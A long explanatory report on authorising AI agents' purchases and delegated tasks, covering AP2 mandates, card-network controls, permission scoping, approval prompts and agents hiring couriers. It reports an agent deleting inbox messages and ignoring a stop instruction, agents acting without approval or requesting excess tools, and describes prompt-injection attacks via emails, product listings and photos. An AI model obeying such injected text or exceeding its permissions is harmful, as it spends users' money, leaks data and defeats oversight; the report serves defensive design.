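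Developers can define new kinds of limit by specifying the data they contain and how to check them. A merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but a rule about arrival times therefore works only with merchants that have agreed on its definition. Other merchants can return an error so that Ana is asked to approve the exact flight.

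The specification expresses the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, so Ana's limit of €350 is written as 35000. But one of its examples gives such a limit as 100.50, which looks like dollars, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00. Software that read 35000 as euros would let the assistant spend up to 100 times Ana's limit.

### What each party checks

The travel site and the payment companies check different parts of the purchase:

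| Party | When Ana approves the purchase | Also when the assistant acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Travel site | The Checkout Mandate has a trusted signature and matches the site's latest checkout | Ana's open mandate names the assistant's key, the merchant is on her list and the items match |
| Wallet service and, where involved, the card network | The Payment Mandate has a trusted signature | The amount, payee, card and any other payment limits match the open mandate |
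| Payment company | The payment token is for this checkout | The open and closed Payment Mandates match, and they belong with the open Checkout Mandate |

AP2 has no built-in price limit for the Checkout Mandate, so the travel site can confirm that Ana accepted flight B but relies on the payment side to enforce the €350 limit. The payment side can't tell whether the €310 is for a flight or a suitcase. If one party skips its checks, the others' checks can't fully replace them.

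None of the checks in the table depend on the assistant being honest. But the assistant drafts both mandates, so an email that hijacks it before Ana signs could add the attacker's flight to the list. Ana's review is the only protection at that point, so the wording of the approval screen is important.

### Using one open mandate twice

Suppose Ana's open mandate names three airlines instead of one travel site. A hijacked assistant buys a ticket from each, for €310, €340 and €290. Every purchase is below €350 and every signature is valid, but Ana has paid €940 for three tickets when she needed only one.

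AP2's specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a signed receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. A success receipt normally means that the mandate is finished. If no receipt arrives, the agent has to wait, because the payment may have gone through.

That rule is of little use if the model is responsible for following it. The documentation therefore suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code, which checks each closed mandate before signing. The model must also be unable to alter the receipts, since a forged rejection would make the mandate available for another purchase. These measures are a sound defence against prompt injection. But the travel site can't see how the assistant's operator stores its keys, and a dishonest operator could sign as many closed mandates as it liked.

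Verifiers have to keep records to enforce the rule themselves. For a mandate that allows one purchase, they need to know whether an earlier attempt is pending, completed or rejected. They have to check and update the record in one step, as with a budget ledger, and keep it until the mandate expires.

Verifiers also need a reliable way to recognise when two requests use the same mandate. In SD-JWT, a hash of everything the agent presents depends on which entries it reveals, so the hash would change if the assistant revealed airline A to its wallet service in one request and airline B in the next. The service should therefore identify the mandate by the part that Ana's wallet app signed, which stays the same.

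The wallet service is in the best position to do this because it receives a request for every payment with Ana's card and later gets a copy of the payment receipt, while each airline sees only its own sale. It could refuse a second token while the first purchase was unresolved. But if the mandate also allowed a card from another bank, each wallet service would see only some of the purchases. Until services share records, an open mandate would be safer if it named a single card.

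AP2 doesn't require any of this tracking for ordinary one-time mandates. Under the specification, wallet services, card networks and payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, so the check is optional. This is a serious gap, because Ana needs these parties to protect her from a misbehaving agent, but they are free to trust the agent to behave well.

AP2 does allow deliberate reuse. Ana could let the assistant buy a train ticket every week, up to 12 times and for no more than €200 in total. Verifiers then have to track when the assistant last used the mandate, how many times it has done so and how much it has spent. The specification requires that the new amount plus all earlier amounts not exceed the budget. It doesn't define how verifiers at different companies should share the total, a problem that sub-agents with a shared budget also face.

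On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, released a draft framework for agent payments. It proposes "Intent Services", where merchants, banks and other authorised parties could register what a customer has allowed an agent to do and check the current state of that permission. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

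A shared record could also solve the problem of the three airlines, if every payment had to be checked against it. But it would give companies a new way to learn about Ana's plans and habits, so access would need strict limits. Comments on the draft closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it yet.

### Handing a mandate to another agent

An open mandate works only with the key it names. If Ana signs one for her assistant, the hotel agent can't use a forwarded copy because it can't produce the required signature. If the assistant shared its key, the hotel agent would again be impersonating the assistant.

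According to AP2's documentation, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but version 0.2 does not cover this. Without such delegation, the hotel agent can find a room and leave the assistant to close the mandate and pay, which keeps all spending in one place. Alternatively, Ana can sign a separate open mandate that names the hotel agent's key and a lower limit, but this requires her to know about the hotel agent and approve it.

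The delegation tokens from the previous section could fill this gap, but the travel site and the wallet service would both have to support the combined format, and AP2 doesn't yet define one.

### A manipulated choice with valid signatures

Mandates protect a purchase after the agent has chosen it. To test what happens before that, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) built a shopping system that followed AP2's human-present flow. Its four agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used made-up customer data. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

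The researchers ran ten trials under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No attack | The agent ranked suitable products first |
| A merchant hid an instruction in a product description | The agent ranked that merchant's product first in 10 of 10 trials |
| A malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data | The system exposed another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials |

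In six of the ten ranking attacks, the winning product clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preference for a certain brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to say how much the attack changed. All the resulting mandates were valid, and the signatures worked as designed, because nobody altered the purchase after the agent chose it.

The data exposure has a different cause. In a typical failure, the attacker claimed to be someone else and the system retrieved that person's data without verifying the claim. An ordinary access check outside the model, based on the login rather than the conversation, would have stopped this. The result is stronger evidence against letting a model decide who may see payment details than against mandates.

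The study is small, and two exposures in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on one shopping request, with attacks that the researchers wrote by hand. That model is well behind today's leading models, and Mellafe Zuvic's tests showed large differences between models in how often they follow injected instructions. The system used AP2's earlier mandates, and the trials didn't cover purchases made while the buyer was absent.

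Debi and colleagues also measured which product came first in a list, not which product people bought. In the human-present flow, the user still sees the final cart and can reject it, but the study didn't test how often people would notice the problem. Ana would probably notice if the assistant offered her a flight to Madrid. She would be less likely to notice that it had left out a Lisbon flight costing €100 less, because the final cart doesn't show the alternatives.

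Version 0.2 of AP2 lists manipulated product discovery among its known threats. It relies on the merchant's signature to guarantee the offer and on the mandate's limits to cap the loss, even if the model chooses badly. This is a reasonable but partial defence. With a €350 limit and no reuse, a hijacked assistant can't turn a flight purchase into a €5,000 loss. But it can still spend the whole €350 on a poor flight from Ana's list, which may be enough for an attacker who takes a small amount from each of many customers. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering the text that reaches the model and checking sensitive actions outside the model. Only a better way of choosing products, such as an independent price comparison, would address the poor choice itself.

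### Other controls from card networks and wallets

AP2 is one of several ways to control an agent's payments, and some of the others solve different problems.

**Mastercard's Verifiable Intent**, developed with Google, is the closest to AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The customer must approve the instructions with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Merchants and banks can each see only the parts they need. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that when an agent buys alone, the record should help the merchant decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation.

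Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates what a user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent proves it. The two overlap, since AP2's signed mandates are also proof. The practical difference is that Verifiable Intent can work with other shopping protocols, so a bank could check the same kind of record wherever the purchase began.

**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** mainly helps merchants recognise agents. The agent signs its web requests with its key, and the merchant uses the matching public key to check that the request comes from an agent Visa has approved. Each signature is valid for one site and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse a copied request on another site or after it expires. The agent can also pass on information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. The protocol lets the travel site admit Ana's assistant while blocking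 unknown bots. The signature doesn't show that Ana set a limit of €350, so another control has to enforce that limit.

**The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a restricted payment token. When Ana confirms a purchase, the assistant's software obtains this token, which is a capability to pay one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant uses the token to charge her, and neither the merchant nor the assistant's model sees her card number. The token doesn't contain a statement signed by Ana, so evidence of what she asked for has to come from the assistant's platform.

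**Prepaid cards and wallet limits** are the simplest option. Ana can put €350 on a virtual card and give the assistant the card number. The card issuer declines any payment above the remaining balance, whatever the assistant or the merchant does. Each purchase reduces the balance, so the assistant can't spend the same €350 twice. Merchants don't need new software, and some issuers can restrict a card to one merchant or a single payment. However, anyone who steals the card number can use it, and the payment record doesn't show what Ana wanted. A limit that exactly matches the price can also block legitimate charges, such as a hotel's deposit hold.

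The differences become clearer if a malicious email persuades the assistant to buy €340 headphones from an unfamiliar shop:

| Control | Would it stop the purchase? |
|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Yes, because Ana's mandates name the travel site |
| Verifiable Intent | Yes, if Ana's instructions name the merchant or product and someone checks them |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Not by itself, because the request still comes from an approved agent |
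| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Yes, if the token is for the travel site |
| Prepaid card with €350 | No, unless the issuer has restricted the card to the travel site |

None of them would stop the assistant from buying a needlessly expensive €340 flight from the travel site, because the purchase is within every limit.

These controls can also be combined. For Ana's flight, an AP2 mandate linked to a virtual card with a €350 limit would work well. The mandate would restrict the purchase and record her approval. The card would cap her loss if a hijacked assistant tried to reuse the mandate, even if the merchant never checked it.

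### Standards at the FIDO Alliance

Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its Payments Technical Working Group is using both as a starting point for specifications for purchases by agents. A second group deals with how people let agents sign in and act for them without handing over their passwords. The FIDO Alliance says that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, and that the leaders of the sign-in group come from companies including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

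These specifications are still in development, and the group may change what it received, so developers who build on AP2 today should expect revisions. The version number in each mandate will help, because software must reject any version it doesn't recognise instead of guessing what the fields mean.

Visa and Mastercard lead the same group, which makes a shared standard more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will differ in how they represent consent and limits. If "at most €350" includes baggage fees in one protocol and excludes them in another, a mandate could pass at one site and fail at the next. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the payment company Ant International is working with both card networks to make their protocols compatible. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet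 Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. Ana's assistant will probably need to support several protocols for the next few years.

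## Turning a request into permissions, and when to ask

Every mechanism described so far enforces the grant it receives, even one that is too broad, as Tran-Truong and colleagues showed with DelegateGuard. Yet Ana gives her assistant only a sentence: "Arrange my Lisbon trip for at most €900." Someone, or some program, has to turn it into permissions like these:

```
calendar   read entries from 14 to 19 June
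flights    buy 1 return ticket to Lisbon for Ana
hotels     book 1 room in Lisbon, 15 to 18 June
payments   total ≤ 900 EUR
expires    10 June, 09:00
the rest   refuse
```

Only the city and the limit come from the sentence. The dates come from Ana's calendar, so an outsider who can send her an invitation might be able to change them. The sentence also leaves some questions open:

| Question | Why the answer matters |
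|---|---|
| Must the fare be refundable? | A cheap ticket is worth nothing if the conference moves |
| May the assistant share her passport number? | The airline may ask for it, but Ana can't take it back afterwards |
| Is a total of €905 acceptable? | Ana might gladly pay €5 more, or €900 might be all her employer will refund |

Software that enforces Ana's €900 limit by comparing numbers has to refuse €905. A model might conclude, perhaps correctly, that Ana wouldn't mind the extra €5, but the same reasoning would then allow €910.

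South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. Ana thinks in tasks, but software enforces limits on resources more reliably because it can list the resources. South and colleagues therefore recommend structured resource permissions as the foundation. They consider plain language too vague to enforce on its own because the meaning of a phrase like "private emails" can depend on the situation.

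### Four sources of policy

| Source | For Ana's trip | What an attacker could change | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | A "book a trip" form from the assistant's developer | Any values that a model fills in, such as the dates | Give every user the same excess permission |
| Organisation's rules | Her employer's limits for travel assistants | Nothing without an administrator's access | Expose several connected systems |
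| Draft by a model | Rules that a model writes from her sentence | Any rule, if the attacker's text reaches the model | Allow something she didn't mean |
| Reconstruction from tools | The fewest permissions that cover the planned tool calls | The plan, and therefore the permissions | Match a tool with the wrong permission |

For real deployments, Tran-Truong and colleagues propose combining DelegateGuard's templates with organisational rules and the user's confirmation, and keeping a signed log of grants. Templates suit common errands, but a travel template probably doesn't include permission to pay someone to collect a poster.

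Organisations usually set rules by role. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent can work across several systems in one workflow, so a misconfigured permission may do more damage than it would in an ordinary service account. Roles are too broad for a single task, so Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes using the role only as the upper limit on an agent's permissions. A classifier then narrows them for the current task, and further rules forbid dangerous combinations.

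But an organisation can't know what each person wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small specialist travel service and be too permissive for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

Models make it easier to adapt rules to each person. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research systems that support permissions for individual users. Six let users write permissions in plain language, and another five predict the policy from context. But an attacker may be able to influence the resulting permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes PAuth, which derives permissions from parts of a written request, and warns that a manipulated prompt could produce broader permissions than the user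 intended.

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation of rules that banned a category, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools got different action labels in different runs.

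### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that works out permissions from the tools a task needs:

1. The agent submits a plan of tool calls.
2. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call, using a list built from the services' public documentation.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. MiniScope asks the user for any scopes the agent doesn't already have.
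5. A checker outside the model compares each call with the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call is allowed.

The third step is harder than it looks because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available operations fall under more than one scope. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B, and the service offers three scopes: {A, C}, {B, D} and {A, B, E}. Choosing the smallest scope for each operation separately gives the agent four operations, while choosing {A, B, E} gives it only three.

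MiniScope treats this as an integer program. Let x_v be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and let c_v be the number of operations that v permits. The solver minimises

Σ c_v · x_v

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On requests that involved several applications, GPT 5's choices permitted 12% more operations than necessary, and those of the open model Qwen 3 permitted more than twice as many. The solver's own answer defined the smallest set, so it could not score below the models. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver still gives an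 exact answer with little computation.

The solver also found excess permissions in six connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used to reach other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read functions, but it requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, including deletion, when scopes that allowed 32 would have been enough.

The smallest set of permissions is not always the safest. Suppose one scope lets the assistant read events and three other kinds of calendar data, while another lets it read and delete events. The solver would select the second because it permits fewer operations. Developers can give dangerous operations a higher penalty, but someone has to choose the penalties. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set.

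The larger weakness is that the agent writes the plan. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates the permissions for that plan and requests full access to Gmail. The user stops the attack by refusing. If the attacker only needs a scope that the agent already has, for example to send a message to a different address, MiniScope doesn't prompt the user.

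### Whether a model may write policy

Mellafe Zuvic forbids a model from writing any part of ScopeGate's policy, including lists of approved accounts, even offline and long before the agent runs. The policy also can't change during a conversation.

South and colleagues would let a model write rules if a person reviews them in a structured form. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in folders with financial data. The model lists the project's directories and adds a rule denying access to "financials2023", and the user corrects and approves the draft. The user needs to read the draft closely, because a rule that names only the 2023 folder wouldn't cover a similar folder created the following year inside an allowed directory.

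The disagreement depends partly on whether an attacker's text can reach the model while it drafts the permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents. A model predicts the permissions for a task before it sees any files or tool output, and ordinary software validates the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task, including any sub-agents. An instruction hidden in a file arrives too late to raise the limit. But this protection fails if Ana pastes the conference organiser's email into her request and the email contains an attack.

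Ordinary code can also compare each draft with fixed limits set by Ana or an administrator, much as Progent compares new rules with old ones, and reject anything broader. A model could then choose which calendar entries the assistant reads, while Ana would set the €900 limit and the account number for the poster payment. Mellafe Zuvic's ban makes sense for payment destinations, because one wrong entry can lose the money. If the ban applied to every rule, people who can't write policies would have only templates written by others.

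### What an approval prompt should show

Telling an agent to ask first is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The software that runs the tools has to block the action until the user approves it.

The user also needs to understand the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, users had approved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it can run any code in that script. A useful prompt for Ana's poster payment might look like this:

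```
Pay €40 to a new recipient?

To:       account ending 7731, never used before
For:      poster collection in Lisbon
Source:   account number from an email received today
Undo:     not possible after payment

[Refuse]   [Allow once]
```

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and the environment the agent was running in. The researchers recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and offering separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. For example, Ana might object only to this account number, or she might not want to pay a stranger at all.

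Ordinary code should fill in the recipient and amount in the approval prompt from the actual tool call, and the prompt should appear where the agent can't alter or answer it, as on AP2's Trusted Surface. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard for this purpose. The agent sends its request to an authorisation server, which contacts Ana on her phone. The agent can do other work until she answers. The request can include an explanation from the agent, but Ana shouldn't rely on it, because an attacker may have influenced the wording.

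Settings can also give a false impression of control. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser for which they found no permission settings. Both products may have changed since then.

### When to interrupt

An interruption is most useful when a mistake would be costly and Ana knows something that the software doesn't. Three rules cover the questions that her sentence left open:

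- Ask before an irreversible action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.
- Ask before sending money or private data to a new recipient, such as her passport number to an airline.
- Ask before exceeding a limit, so that Ana decides about the €905 total.

The assistant can search for hotels without asking the user. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. The assistant could use either method when it reserves a room with free cancellation.

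A threshold for asking the user needs a running total, as a budget does. If the assistant has to ask only about single payments above €50, a malicious email could get it to make three payments of €40 without asking.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

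Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. On this evidence, adding a person's approval to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it has made automated review the default on most of its plans. The post doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands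 in the same test.

Yan studied people without a software background, who are more like Ana. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

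| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance protected participants least, although only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, but felt about as much in control as the other groups.

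Yan can't say why the group that set its own rules approved more. Its members saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so the more cautious among them may have avoided some prompts by choosing "never". That would explain only part of the difference. Of the 31 people in this group who saw the prompt for unrequested travel insurance, 19 (61%) approved it, compared with 35% in the group that decided every action. If the four who didn't see the prompt had all refused, the rate would still have been 54%.

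People caught far more bad actions in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, while Anthropic's testers judged computer commands over longer sessions. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the different participants and tasks. Yan's participants also had no real money or data at stake.

Automated review has other drawbacks. Michael and Roesner object that it often gives users little information or control. An attacker can also target the reviewer, since it is a model too. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks, and still missed 7% after improvements. When a reviewer refers a decision to a person, the protection depends on that person's answer. Yan's model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

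### Asking in advance, at each step or when needed

South's white paper describes a conflict between least privilege and avoiding consent fatigue. Permission granted in advance has to be broad, because nobody knows exactly what a flexible agent will need, while narrow permissions require frequent requests. In one example, an analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes in a few seconds, so nobody could review them one by one.

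| When the system asks | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | One decision, before the agent has read any untrusted text | Permissions that are too broad or don't fit the task |
| At each step | The user sees the actual recipient and amount | Fatigue |
| When the agent needs more | Permissions start small and grow only if necessary | A hijacked agent can ask for more |

MCP's rules favour the third option, and so does MiniScope, which lets users allow a scope once, for the session or permanently. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, the simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. This shows how often MiniScope would prompt users, but not how well real people would answer.

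Agents may also ask for more than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. When an agent's permissions are expanded, they should later be reduced again. "Allow once" permissions expire automatically, while "always allow" permissions last until the user remembers to revoke them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

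South's white paper suggests letting people approve an intention such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", which software then translates into narrow permissions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions. But people may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they are better at noticing danger in plans.

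It would be sensible for Ana to review the permissions once before the assistant starts and answer a few prompts later. During the review, she could also settle the questions about refundable fares and the passport number. Later prompts would cover only new recipients, irreversible actions she hadn't already approved, and totals above €900. If she is asleep when a prompt arrives, the assistant has to wait, even if the fare rises. Treating silence as approval would let an attacker get a payment through by requesting it at night.

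## When an agent delegates to a person

Ana's assistant can't carry a poster, so it has to hire someone in Lisbon to collect it. Unlike a program, the courier can notice that a request looks suspicious and refuse it. But the courier may remember Ana's hotel long after every permission has expired, and loses an afternoon's pay if the assistant cancels at the last minute. The terms of the job therefore have to protect both Ana and the courier.

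*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes delegation from a person to an AI agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a person. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, so it is more useful for deciding what the terms of a task should cover than for predicting how well those terms would work.

A person may have any of three roles in an agent's work:

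| Role | Example | What the system has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | Ana approves the €40 payment | She sees the true amount and recipient |
| Carry out a task | The courier collects the poster | The courier gets only the access and information the errand needs |
| Use authority the agent lacks | A payroll clerk changes a record at the assistant's request | The assistant can't use the clerk to do something forbidden |

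Approval prompts help only people who approve actions. Couriers and clerks need other safeguards.

### Setting the terms of a task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that should shape how an agent delegates it. Four matter most for the poster:

| Property | Ana's poster | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how bad a failure would be | She would have to print another one | A basic check of the courier is enough |
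| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effects | A shop can reprint a poster, but Ana may not get her money back | Hold the €40 until delivery |
| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | The print shop and the conference office can each confirm a handover | Pay when both have confirmed |
| Privacy: how much sensitive information the task needs | Two addresses and an order number | Share nothing else |

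Collecting Ana's passport would involve the same walk across Lisbon but require much stricter terms, because a thief could misuse it and she couldn't travel without it.

Permissions depend on the same properties. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions, based for instance on an agent's reputation. For critical tasks, they would grant access only when an agent needs it and only until the task ends, sometimes requiring a person's approval first. They also suggest meta-permissions, which limit what an agent may grant to others. For example, Ana could let her assistant authorise someone to collect a poster but not a passport.

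To carry such limits, they sketch a "delegation capability token", a macaroon or Biscuit wrapped around an existing credential. In their example, the holder can use a Google Drive server only to read one project folder. They offer this as an illustration, not a finished design.

They also propose liability firebreaks for long delegation chains. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. If the courier wanted to send a friend instead, the marketplace could guarantee the result, or the assistant could ask Ana for new authority. Software has no money of its own to pay damages, so its operator would have to accept the liability, and whether that arrangement held would depend on the law.

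### What the courier knows and can collect

The courier needs to know where to collect the poster, where to take it, the deadline, the pay and the proof required. The courier should also know that an AI agent wrote the request, and how to reach a person if something goes wrong. The courier doesn't need Ana's phone number, hotel or flight times, because the conference office can keep the poster until she arrives.

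The right to collect it can be equally narrow:

```
code:      604 218
item:      one poster, order 5512
shop:      the print shop in Lisbon
valid:     9 June, until 18:00
uses:      1
excludes:  changing, reprinting or cancelling the order
```

The assistant's own permissions end at 09:00 on 10 June, so under the attenuation rule the collection right can't last longer than that.

The assistant registers the code with the shop and sends it to the courier. At the counter, the shop checks the code, the order and the date, hands over the poster and marks the code as used. A shop without suitable software could write the code on the package and cross it out at pickup.

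This code is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it could collect the poster first. The shop could prevent that by checking the courier's identity document, or by accepting the code only from an app that holds the courier's key. With an identity check, the shop would learn who the courier is, which seems excessive for picking up a poster but reasonable for picking up a passport.

Ana can cancel the code until the courier uses it, but she can't make the courier forget an address. So limiting what a person learns at the start is even more important than limiting what a program learns.

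### Holding and releasing the €40

If Ana pays in advance, the courier could disappear with the money. If she pays afterwards, she could refuse to pay for work the courier has done. Escrow reduces both risks by having a third party hold the money and release it under agreed conditions:

1. The escrow service takes the €40, and the budget ledger records that the assistant can't spend it on anything else.
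2. The courier accepts the terms, including the deadline and the proof required.
3. The shop confirms that it has handed over order 5512.
4. The conference office confirms that it has received the package.
5. The escrow service pays the courier.

Splitting the errand into collection and delivery gives each part its own proof that it was done. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition. They say an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and should otherwise divide it into smaller parts.

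Their framework has four forms of verification: inspecting the result, asking a trusted third party, using a cryptographic proof, or rewarding several agents for agreeing on an answer. The shop and the conference office are the trusted third parties here. Cryptography can show that the shop's key signed a confirmation, but not that the package contains Ana's poster.

A photograph from the courier would be weaker proof, because the courier could edit it or take it before losing the poster. The courier could also attack the assistant by putting text in the photograph. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest worker might use prompt injection in this way against a model that judges completed work. Ordinary code should therefore release the money when both confirmations arrive.

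The terms also have to cover errands that go wrong:

| What happens | What the escrow service does |
|---|---|
| The courier never goes to the shop | Returns €40 to Ana |
| Ana cancels after the courier has set off | Pays the agreed compensation and returns the rest |
| The shop can't find the poster | Pays for the wasted journey and returns the rest |
| The shop confirms collection, but nobody confirms delivery | Keeps the €40 until someone settles the dispute |

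In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, contracts should protect the worker as rigorously as the party that delegates. This principle implies that workers should be compensated for cancelled work. Their default is to treat work as successful unless someone challenges it within a set period. This would suit Ana's errand, because the assistant may have lost its authority before payment is due. But they also want workers to deposit money before starting, which could exclude people who need a €40 job.

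AP2's mandates could authorise the payment, but Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 has no built-in escrow and no way to take a payment back. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that provides some of what AP2 lacks. Before an agent can spend money, ordinary code makes eight checks, including whether the agent has paid this recipient before, and refers any payment that fails a check to a person. The buyer's and seller's agents both sign the terms, so neither side can change them alone, and a separate escrow contract can verify the signatures. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions with a typical delay below 0.2 seconds, and specifies experiments to test this. A courier without an agent would need an app that could sign the terms.

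### Agents that already hire people

Agents can find workers on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and describes a process much like Ana's. The requester specifies the task and the proof required, chooses a worker or lets an agent choose, reviews the proof, and releases the payment from escrow. The main difference is that the requester decides whether the proof is good enough.

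Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes another case, in which an agent wanted someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. The public listing gave the building, the date and the exact time, so any reader could have learned where to find David. A marketplace could avoid this by showing the meeting place only to the worker who gets the job.

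*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers all 303 public listings on RentAHuman on 20 February, of which 99 (32.7%) had come through MCP or another programming interface. People can use those interfaces too, and some agents may have posted through the ordinary website, so the number of listings posted by agents is unknown. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a listing came from an agent. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 listings, including all 99 that came through programming interfaces.

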